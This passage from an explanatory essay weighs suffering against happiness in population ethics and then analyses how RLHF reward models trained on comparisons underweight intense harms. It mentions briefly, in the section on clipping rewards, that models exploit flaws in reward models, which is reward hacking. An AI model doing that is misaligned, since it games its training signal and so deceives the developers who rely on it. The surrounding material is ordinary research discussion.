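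Knutsson objects that nobody has said what one unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares asking whether H = D to asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons" or "pridons", units of fear and pride. We can't answer either question until someone defines the units, and the definition that makes H equal to D may not be the one that matters morally. He also points out that H = D would not imply that the greatest pleasure is as intense as the worst pain, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper to build than hardware for pleasure even if it used energy no more efficiently.

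There are also positive reasons to expect an asymmetry between pleasure and suffering. Vinding's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering) mentions the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain and disturbance are gone. If so, a contented person is already at the top of the scale, while the worst suffering is far below anything most people have felt. Vinding also argues that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it might persist in a competitive future. And some people who have felt intense pleasure but only moderate pain still prioritize suffering, so a lack of great pleasure can't easily explain their view.

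These arguments support an asymmetry but don't show how large it is. If the worst pain were ten times as intense as the greatest pleasure, numbers and moral weight would still have to account for a factor of 100. The Epicurean view would have a much larger effect, because it holds that a happy life has no positive value to lose.

### Happy people who never exist

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Some assign it a higher weight. Others accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

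The Asymmetry greatly reduces L, the value that extinction destroys. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a future in which 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of life. If the absence of those future lives is not a loss, extinction destroys only the remaining years of people alive today. With 8 billion people and 40 years each, that is 3.2 × 10¹¹ years, about 30 million times fewer. Even if the worst pain is no more intense than the greatest pleasure, a miserable future of the same size would then easily pass the threshold of 1,000. This choice in population ethics matters far more than any plausible change to the pain scale.

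Vinding defends the priority of suffering by arguing that nobody misses the happiness when a happy person never exists, whereas someone in agony needs help now. He adds that if pleasure could outweigh suffering, it would be right to torture some people whenever this gave enough pleasure to others. Defenders of symmetry between pleasure and suffering often reply that such cases are unrealistic. Vinding answers that choosing to create happy people instead of preventing agony involves a similar trade-off.

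The simplest version of the Asymmetry also has the unwelcome implication that a billion years of flourishing with one miserable life in it is worse than an empty universe, because happy lives add nothing. People may also have evolved to fear pain more than is reasonable. Vinding replies that they have evolved to cling to life as well, citing the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of an "existence bias". Both biases are plausible, and nobody knows which has more influence on moral judgments.

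Someone who is unsure which moral view is right may still have reason to prioritise s-risks, because severe suffering is bad on almost every view, while views differ on what makes a future good. The guide also describes an opposing argument, that preventing extinction gives people time to discover what matters. But that benefit depends on people keeping control of the future, and in many s-risk scenarios they have already lost it.

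### An hour of agony against a universe of headaches

Lexical priority is the view that some suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering. On this view, the threshold of 1,000 is irrelevant when one option would prevent extreme suffering and the other would prevent only mild suffering. If extreme suffering also takes priority over happiness, no amount of lost happiness could make extinction the greater concern.

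A practical version needs no such rule. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, points out that if badness rises fast enough with intensity, one case of the worst suffering could outweigh all the mild suffering that could physically exist. The required rise is very steep. Pettigrew's long future contains about 9 × 10²² hours of life. If agony is R times as intense as mild pain and badness is intensity to the power k, an hour of agony outweighs mild pain in all those hours when

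Rᵏ > 9 × 10²².

For R = 100, k must be at least 11.5, and even for R = 10,000 it must be about 5.7. If badness rose only with the square of intensity (k = 2), agony would have to be about 300 billion times as intense as mild pain. A larger future would raise these figures.

Lexical priority also faces an objection from a chain of small steps. The chain starts with an hour of agony at an intensity of 100, on a scale where mild pain is 1. Ten hours at 95 seem worse, and a hundred hours at about 90 seem worse still. Each step cuts the intensity by 5% and multiplies the duration by ten, so after 90 steps the pain is mild and lasts 10⁹⁰ hours, spread over many people. If each stage is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, the mild pain is worse than the hour of agony.

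A defender of the practical version can accept every step, because the universe couldn't hold enough hours of the mild pain at the end. In Pettigrew's future, the hours run out after 22 steps, when the pain's intensity is still 32. But this reply depends on needing ten times as many hours at each step. If 20% more hours are enough to make up for a 5% drop in intensity, the whole chain takes only 13 million hours, fewer than a city of a million people lives through in a day.

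Someone who believes in lexical priority as a matter of principle has to reject part of the argument. They could posit an abrupt threshold, such as the point at which pain becomes unbearable. Then no number of hours of pain just below the threshold could be as bad as one hour just above it, which is hard to believe if the two pains feel almost the same. The threshold seems less arbitrary if something else changes there, such as that the sufferer can no longer accept the pain for any reward.

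Other lexical views have no sharp line. One way to develop them is to let statements be partly true. If each of the 90 comparisons is 99% true, and the missing 1% accumulates, the conclusion may be only 10% true. This explains why every step seems right and the conclusion seems wrong, but it requires an unusual logic. Another way is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, but then there is sometimes no best option.

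In practice, abrupt and gradual thresholds may lead to similar decisions, because we rarely know how much a being is suffering. Vinding compares a billion small animals that each have a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering with a million larger ones that each have a 51% chance. The expected number of animals with that capacity is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second. So someone who cares only about extreme suffering should still help beings whose suffering is probably mild.

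### Tiny probabilities

The same reasoning can make a very small chance of extreme suffering more important than a great deal of certain, milder suffering. Philosophers call this result fanaticism. Critics raise this objection to s-risk work in general, because a bad enough outcome can outweigh other concerns however unlikely it is, as long as its probability is above zero.

Avoiding fanaticism is difficult without accepting something equally strange. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life, and dies that night.

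Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must either accept long shots at enormous payoffs (which they call "reckless"), refuse some enormous improvement because of a tiny extra risk ("timid"), or give up transitivity. The paradox also applies to years of suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid a minuscule chance of vastly more. A timid person would refuse to greatly reduce the amount of suffering if doing so made suffering slightly more likely.

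If we rank options by expected value, being timid about suffering requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, since further years of misery don't seem to matter less when many have come before them.

S-risk researchers mostly reply that the probabilities of s-risks aren't tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that astronomical suffering could arise in many separate ways, through familiar causes such as cruelty, indifference and nature, with technology and larger populations increasing the scale. If there were ten independent routes with a probability of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. This is a fair answer to the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which even a minuscule chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. But it works better for s-risks in general than for the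 most extreme futures, which supply the largest values of B and may have only one or two routes leading to them.

### Caution about the worst case

Pettigrew asks what happens if we replace expected value with a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. His model has four possible futures, measured in years of extraordinarily happy life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
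| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the model, the miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good, so there is no asymmetry in intensity or moral weight. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 raises the chances of the other futures in proportion. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, expected value rises by about a billion happy years.

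Pettigrew then applies a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the outcomes and replaces x, the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, with xᵏ. When k is above 1, bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderately cautious, a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird is worth about the same as seeing 35 for certain.

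For the best future, the weight falls from 10⁻⁵ to

(10⁻⁵)^1.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁸.

The weight for the worst future rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Misery now counts for nearly five times as much as happiness, so under this rule preventing extinction makes things worse, and hastening it is better than doing nothing. In this model, the switch happens at k ≈ 1.4. If the miserable future were ten times as bad, the switch would happen at about 1.2, so a steeper pain scale would reduce the caution needed.

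Pettigrew compares only preventing extinction, hastening it and doing nothing. The picture changes if we add projects that shift probability between the mediocre future and one of the extreme ones. Suppose each project changes the probability it targets by 0.1% of its current value:

| Project | Gain in expected value | Gain with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make extinction less likely | 1 billion | −9 million |
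| Make the miserable future less likely | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Make the happy future more likely | 100 billion | 0.5 billion |

A risk-averse person would do much better by preventing misery directly than by hastening extinction. Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer to make the best future more likely. Risk aversion can therefore give suffering risks priority even when pleasure and pain are symmetrical.

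The table also shows why L needs care. Survival usually leads to the mediocre future, so extinction loses only about 10¹⁴ happy years on average. The miserable future is therefore 100,000 times as bad as extinction, even though it is only as bad as the best future is good. It is also 100,000 times less likely than extinction, which is why the first two projects have the same expected value.

Pettigrew thinks that even people who aren't cautious themselves may have to choose cautiously for others. He imagines eight climbers roped together. Five want to risk a dangerous route to the summit, and three want to turn back. He thinks their leader should turn back, because the views of more cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could seriously harm them. But he doesn't think they should have a veto, because a government may build nuclear power stations even if some citizens reasonably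 fear them.

Many readers will take the conclusion about extinction as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew remains agnostic about which lesson to draw. One candidate is the formula xᵏ. At even odds, k = 1.5 reduces the weight of a good outcome by less than a third, but at odds of 1 in 100,000 the reduction is more than 300-fold. Researchers can't infer from people's choices in ordinary gambles whether their caution grows that much at such long odds, just as they can't infer from ratings of moderate heat how much a severe burn would hurt.

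## What reward models trained on comparisons do with intensity

People who rank futures or charities by suffering have to choose openly how much worse one outcome is than another, while an AI system trained on human preferences learns this indirectly, from raters who mostly say only which of two answers is better. The system may treat a dangerous answer as slightly or vastly worse than a clumsy one, depending on how the training method turns those choices into numbers.

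### From choices to scores

Training starts with a prompt x, such as a user's question. A language model writes two responses, and a human rater picks one. The reward model is usually another language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y), as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

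P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response).

If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

Developers then train a language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This two-stage method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that the second stage ideally multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results. If β = 1 and two responses were equally likely at first,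 a score gap of 5 makes the higher-scoring one about 148 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. The second stage therefore depends on the size of the gaps, although raters never reported how large they were.

The formula uses only the difference in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predictions, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) gives the example of stretching a scale from 0–1 to 0–10. A gap of 0.5 becomes a gap of 5, and the predicted share of choices going to the higher-scored option rises from 62% to 99.3%, though the order of the options is the same.

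Rater inconsistency sets the unit of a reward model's score. If raters were ten times as inconsistent about grief as about grammar, a difference in how responses handle grief would produce a score gap a tenth as large as a grammar difference that mattered equally to them.

### Where the signal runs out

Because the method infers strength of preference from consistency of choice, it has little to go on once raters nearly always agree:

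| Lead in score | Better option chosen | Worse option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 time in 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 time in 149 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 time in 22,000 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 1 time in 3.3 million |

In comparison data, a reward lead of 5 differs from a lead of 10 only in how often the lower-scoring response is chosen. If the lead is 5, about 450 comparisons of the same two responses give a 95% chance that this happens at least once, so 450 unanimous choices are good evidence that the lead is larger. Telling a lead of 10 from a lead of 15 takes about 66,000 comparisons, and each further 5 points multiplies the number by about 148. Real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair of responses.

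Rater mistakes further limit how well scores reflect intensity. If raters click the wrong button 1% of the time, the better option can't win more than 99% of choices, and its estimated lead in score can't exceed log 99 ≈ 4.6, whatever the stakes. If raters never choose the worse option, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, but only from 0.007 at a lead of 5 to 0.00005 at a lead of 10, so the size of the lead depends largely on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

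Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing new responses with those of a successively improved model, which keeps the scores of the compared responses close. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed grows with the seventh power of the range of scores, whereas for earlier methods it grew exponentially. Close comparisons can be chained to measure a large gap. If ten steps of 1 point separate two responses, 100 comparisons at each step, or 1,000 in total, are enough to estimate the 10-point gap to within about 1.4 points.

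For pain, such a chain would count the confusable steps between a mild pain and a severe one. This is close to Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable difference, and it has the same weakness, because the steps may not be equally bad. Suppose v is the badness of a pain, and raters judge A worse than B with probability

v_A / (v_A + v_B).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with log v as the score. On this reading, a gap of 5 means that one pain is 148 times as bad as the other, and a gap of 10 means 22,000 times. The same choices fit equally well if scores measure badness directly, in which case a gap of 10 is just twice the difference in badness of a gap of 5.

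### Other shapes of noise

The formula also assumes that raters' errors follow a logistic curve, a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred scores. The curve makes little difference when an option wins about half its comparisons, but a large difference when it wins nearly all of them. Suppose one option wins 99.3% of its comparisons and another wins 99.995%. With logistic errors, the second option's inferred lead in score is twice the first's. It is 1.6 times as large with normal errors, and nearly 150 times as large with errors from a Cauchy curve, which has very heavy tails.

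Kallus shows that developers don't have to assume a curve. The score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so enough varied comparisons determine the curve. The scores are then fixed except for one common multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt. But the method assumes that errors follow the same curve for every prompt, which is doubtful if raters find some subjects harder to judge than others.

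Even with the right curve, how consistently people prefer one response to another would not measure how much the difference matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both improvements win almost 100% of the time, so both get similar leads in reward.

### A dangerous error against better style

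Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always pick the best available model if its only data is which of two responses to each prompt is better. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous dosage error on one prompt, model B has better style on another, and they are otherwise identical. One developer values avoiding the error at 100 and the better style at 0.2. A second developer prefers the same response on each prompt but values the better style more than avoiding the error. The two developers produce identical labels, so any algorithm gives them the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more labels of this kind doesn't help, because those would be identical too.

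Comparisons would be enough to find the best model if one model were best on every prompt, but in practice training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test prompts during Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended up with a higher loss than at the start.

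To measure what the labels leave out, they asked five raters for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical, and for some of the data raters instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The raters made over 25,000 judgments and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The method then fits scores by minimising

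(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)²,

where w is the stated price, after dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation. In one example, a list of data structures was worth 6.34 more than a reply consisting only of a spreadsheet error message. In another, a more polished explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than a chattier one.

In the first of three experiments, raters chose between two models that differed on just three prompts. Training with prices favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as right when the rater was indifferent.)

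This experiment suggests that raters can supply the missing information without giving numbers. They compared whole models across several prompts at once, so their choices showed which improvements mattered more. The theorem covers only comparisons within a single prompt.

The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of human raters. Prices gave a 50% higher average score than DPO, but the same kind of score served as both the label and the test, which favours a method trained on its exact size. The third experiment trained a chatbot on the human prices:

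| Measure | DPO | With prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Price weighting made the chatbot more sensitive to substance and less sensitive to style, as intended. But both versions were barely better than chance at identifying the preferred response. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because price weighting outperformed DPO at all three strengths of the drift penalty tested, but the price-weighted figure varied from 28% to 76% depending on that strength.

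### The strategy that always comes second

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* how large the loss can be, even with unlimited comparisons and error-free raters. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned earlier, plus a rule for choosing which one to use. Because the model can't perfectly tell questions apart, it must sometimes use the same strategy for questions that need different ones.

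Suppose it can't distinguish three questions at all and has to choose one strategy for all of them. The strategies' values, with numbers chosen to fit an example from the paper, are:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each question. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A even though C is the best overall. If C were worth only 0.1 on each question, the comparisons would be the same, but A would be the right choice.

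Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based on comparisons has this problem. With m strategies, there are always some values for which the best possible model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. Random errors don't necessarily help. When the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value, the worst-case factor grows at least as fast as m. These worst-case results don't show how much a typical chatbot loses. They hold even when raters agree, and disagreement causes further problems when developers combine the preferences of many users.

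Precautions against rare disasters can easily end up like strategy C. A chatbot that checks whether a user is in danger might be slightly more tedious in 99 conversations and prevent a catastrophe in the hundredth. It would then lose 99 of 100 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this with backtracking, where a model rechecks its reasoning partway through. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater and gave it pairs of correct answers to 50 questions. It usually chose the answer without backtracking, even though backtracking helps on problems the model would otherwise get wrong.

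A little numerical data can help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor if it also receives about log² m numerical ratings. For example, raters could flag especially bad responses or say how large a particular difference is.

### What "slightly better" means

Many raters indicate how strong a preference is with labels such as "significantly better" or "slightly better". In the RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces these labels to a winner and a loser before training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

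Llama 2's developers tried using the grades as margins. The loss pushed the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected one's by an extra 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade. This assumes that the grades are equally spaced, and nothing in the data supports the numbers.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means a reward lead of log 3 ≈ 1.1. In their tests, a larger reward model supplied the labels. On an outside benchmark, a small Llama model trained on winner-or-loser labels judged 76.7% of pairs correctly. Adding ties raised this to 80.2%, and using five grades raised it to 81.0%.

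The finer labels clearly help a model learn which response is better. But a label defined by the share of people who agree still measures consensus, so a rater who followed the instruction would give the spelling correction and the medical correction the same top grade. The percentage is also partly a choice. The summary of the later conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as its example for "slightly better", which would make the lead only 0.4.

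The model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns the spacing between grades from data. It learns thresholds on the difference in scores, and each grade covers the range between two thresholds. On new examples, it predicted the exact grade, out of seven, 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Adding thresholds to an already trained reward model gave at most 16% and 49%.

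The thresholds also adjust to raters who use the labels differently. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one grade, the model ranked responses about as well as before. This is useful for ranking, but it also shows that the method relies little on what the words mean. The thresholds are in the same units of inconsistency as the scores, and the scale can grow without limit unless the developer penalises large thresholds. The top grade, "significantly better", has no upper threshold, so it covers every gap beyond the last threshold, just as a rating of 10 covers every pain beyond a certain point.

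*ResponseRank* (2025) uses side signals such as response times to estimate how strongly raters prefer one response over another, so that raters don't have to report it. But people may spot a spelling mistake as quickly as a dangerous dose, in which case response times wouldn't show which error is more serious.

### Numbers from raters who aren't suffering

Asking raters for numbers avoids the limit on what consistent comparisons can reveal, but training then reproduces however the raters convert their judgments into numbers. Suppose a dangerous answer is 10,000 times as bad as a lapse in style, and raters report the square root of badness, giving 100 and 1. A model trained on these numbers will score the dangerous answer higher if it comes with 101 improvements in style, when it should take more than 10,000. This is still much better than counting each flaw as one loss, so numerical labels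 can reduce the problem but don't solve it.

The numbers may also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot without a real opinion. In two datasets, leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

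Prices also depend on the rater's wealth, as they did in the Zurich pain experiments. Dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation removes differences in how much raters value money, but it also removes real differences between the examples they saw. If one rater judged answers about torture and another judged answers about punctuation, their prices would have the same spread afterwards. In Whitfill and Slocum's training data, no two raters priced the same example, so we can't tell from the prices alone which kind of difference the adjustment removed.

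A price also measures what the better response is worth to the rater, who may not be the person harmed by the worse one. The instructions asked raters for the most they would happily spend to get the response they preferred, so another person's agony affects the price only as far as the rater imagines it and cares about it.

Extreme labels are hard to use even when they are correct. Under a squared-error loss, predicting 0 for one label of 1,000 adds as much to the loss as predicting 0 for a million labels of 1. Developers would have to either trust a few extreme answers or cap them, as health economists did with states worse than death. A cap would again hide the difference between severe and extreme harm.

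Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another source of numerical data. A rater who is indifferent between a small flaw for certain and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous answer treats the disaster as 10,000 times as bad as the flaw. Comparisons are informative when choices are close, and long odds can make a choice close even when one outcome is extreme. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates utilities from such choices while allowing for mistakes. The results are still in units of the raters' inconsistency, but that unit cancels in the ratio of two gaps. However, as with lotteries over pain, the ratios also reflect how people respond to risk, and those responses may be unreliable at odds of 1 in 10,000.

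## Adding up users who care unequally

Suppose ten people use the same chatbot, and its developer must choose between two ways of answering, A and B. Compared with B, A makes nine of them better off by 1 unit each and the tenth worse off by L units. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, A wins nine to one, whatever L is. If we add up the gains and losses instead, A's total is 9 − L, so B is better once L exceeds 9. Following the majority leaves the group worse off by 1 unit in total if L is 10, and by 991 units if L is 1,000.

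Real raters are inconsistent, and how inconsistent they are depends partly on how much they care. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the nine chooses A 73% of the time, while the tenth chooses A 27% of the time if L = 1 and almost never if L = 9. Over all ten users, A wins 68.5% of comparisons at L = 1 and 65.8% at both L = 9 and L = 1,000. A reward model trained on the pooled choices therefore gives A a lead of about 0.65 at both of these higher values, even though the tenth user's preference outweighs the other nine combined once L exceeds 9.

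Micha (2025) reports in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted in the standard way can also rank a response above one that every rater prefers, when the reward has to be a linear function of a response's features.

### How much a vote count can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how bad this can get. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population of users where that ratio is highest. In the ten-user example, suppose the nine value A at 1 and B at 0, and the tenth values A at 0 and B at L. The average utility is then 0.9 for A and L/10 for B, so if L = 90, choosing A gives a ratio of 10. Such ratios are meaningful only if the utility scale has a true zero. If both answers gave everyone another 100 units, the averages would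 be 100.9 and 109, and the ratio would be only 1.08.

In this model, each user gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses x and y by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score gap of β(u(x) − u(y)). Here β is how strongly a difference in utility affects users' choices, not the penalty for drifting from the original language model. Everyone has the same β, so a user who chooses more consistently counts as caring more. When two responses differ in utility by 1/β, users choose the one they value more 73% of the time. The largest possible difference is β times as large.

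Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and almost exactly β/2 from β = 5 upwards. To see why, take β = 10 and a large number of responses. About 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of the others. Yet each response wins exactly half its comparisons against every other, so nobody could find the special one from the votes.

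The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so counting votes underweights strong preferences. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of each vote only 20 times as far from 50%. If that probability rose linearly with the strength of the preference, counting votes would add up intensities correctly.

The unavoidable loss therefore depends on the intensity scale. Suppose people correctly judge a one-point difference at the bottom of a 0–10 scale 73% of the time. If the steps are equal, the full range is ten times that difference, so β = 10 and the guarantee can't be better than a fivefold loss. If intensity doubles with each point (using 2^r − 1), the full range is 1,023 times the first step, and the limit is about a 500-fold loss.

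The guarantees for particular methods, when β is large, are:

| Distortion | Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model free to change completely | Between β and the order of β² | β/2 |
| Model must stay near its original behaviour | At least exponential in β | β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback comes out best, with the strongest possible guarantee. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a mix of responses and score by how often users prefer their mix to the other player's. It then trains the model on a mix that no permitted rival can beat. It would still choose A in the ten-user example, because with only two options the unbeatable mix is whichever option wins the vote. The loss there is L/9, well within the guarantee of about L/2.

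### A response that two users in 10,000 want

The exponential loss for standard training arises when the responses people compare differ greatly from those the model can write. An example with β = 10 has three responses and 10,000 users:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original model almost never writes c, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, so training can only shift the model between a and b. The average utility of a is 0.1 and that of b is 0.0002. Suppose c appears in the comparison data 30,000 times as often as a or b, perhaps because the data came from a better model. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Out of 100,000 comparisons with c, a wins about 22 and b wins about 25, because of the two users who love b. Standard training therefore favours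 b, even though its average utility is 500 times lower. If β = 20, a similar example with a minority of one in 100 million makes training favour a response whose average utility is 5 million times lower.

### What clipping rewards does

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this exponential loss isn't a basic property of RLHF. They analysed a version that clips rewards, cutting off scores beyond a limit before the language model trains on them. Developers already clip rewards to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes clipping and rescaling as common ways to do this.

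*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the conditions for the most favourable result. Both responses in every comparison must come independently from the original model, β must be at least 1, and the number of comparisons must be unlimited. The distortion is then of order β, which matches Nash learning up to a constant factor. When the data come from another source, Oko and colleagues find that distortion is roughly proportional to β × B in a representative case. B limits the logarithm of the mismatch between the data and the model, so if some response appears in the data a million times as often as the model would write it, B is about 14.

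The three-response example shows how clipping can help. The reward model scores response a about 8.4 points below c, and response b about 8.3 points below c. If the developer treats all scores more than 5 points below c as equal, a and b tie, and the model keeps producing both. Users then get about half the best achievable average instead of a 500th of it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle, and its lay summary says that RLHF doesn't usually break down simply because users differ. That is reassuring if intensities span a narrow range. If β is 1,000, a distortion of order β guarantees users only roughly a thousandth of the best achievable average utility. Typical losses could be far smaller than this worst case, but with heavy-tailed intensities the guarantee still allows very large losses.

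Clipping also hides differences between severe harms. With a limit of 5, a response that everyone finds 6 units worse than the best one gets the same score as a response that everyone finds 6,000 units worse, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid the second more than the first. Clipping the pooled score makes no difference for the tenth user, because A's lead is only 0.65, well below the limit, and L had already dropped out when the developer pooled the votes.

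### Different rules for the same ten people

Suppose the developer somehow knew every user's utilities. The choice would still depend on how to combine them. Let B give everyone 0, and let A give nine people 1 and the tenth −L:

| Rule | Chooses B when | What must be comparable between people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Never | Nothing |
| Sum | L > 9 | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Sum, each person's gain or loss clipped at 5 | Never | Sizes up to 5 |
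| Sum, clipped at 20 | L > 9 | Sizes up to 20 |
| Worst-off first | L > 0 | How well off each person is |
| Equal range for each person | Never | Nothing, because the rule sets all ranges equal |

The plain sum requires all users to report in the same unit. If the tenth user's "20" means what the others call "2", the sum gives the wrong answer. Comparing reports between people is as doubtful here as in happiness surveys.

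Clipping each person's utility makes the sum less sensitive to such errors, but it also treats all losses beyond the limit as equal. With a limit of 20, losses of 25 and 25,000 both count as 20. A developer who had to choose would then harm one person by 25,000 rather than two people by 25 each, because the clipped totals are 20 and 40.

Putting the worst-off person first protects the tenth user completely, even from a loss of 0.01 that would bring the others 9 units. This rule also requires knowing how well off people are, which choices don't reveal. If the tenth user started with 100 units more than the others and L were 5, the worst-off people would be the nine who get 0 under B, and the rule would choose A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. Choices don't determine where each person's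 zero lies, and under mild conditions only a weighted sum, plus a constant, gives the same ranking whichever zeros we pick. That excludes the worst-off rule and the product of everyone's utilities, which Skyrms and Narens considered for combining happiness.

Under the equal-range rule, everyone's best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0. With only A and B available, this amounts to a majority vote. If we add a response T that would make everyone worse off by 1,000, the gap between A and B shrinks to about 0.001 of the range for each of the nine, or 0.009 in total, and to L/1,000 for the tenth. B now wins once L exceeds about 9, as it does under the sum, although nobody would choose T. So whether the size of the tenth user's loss affects the result depends on which bad options are on the list.

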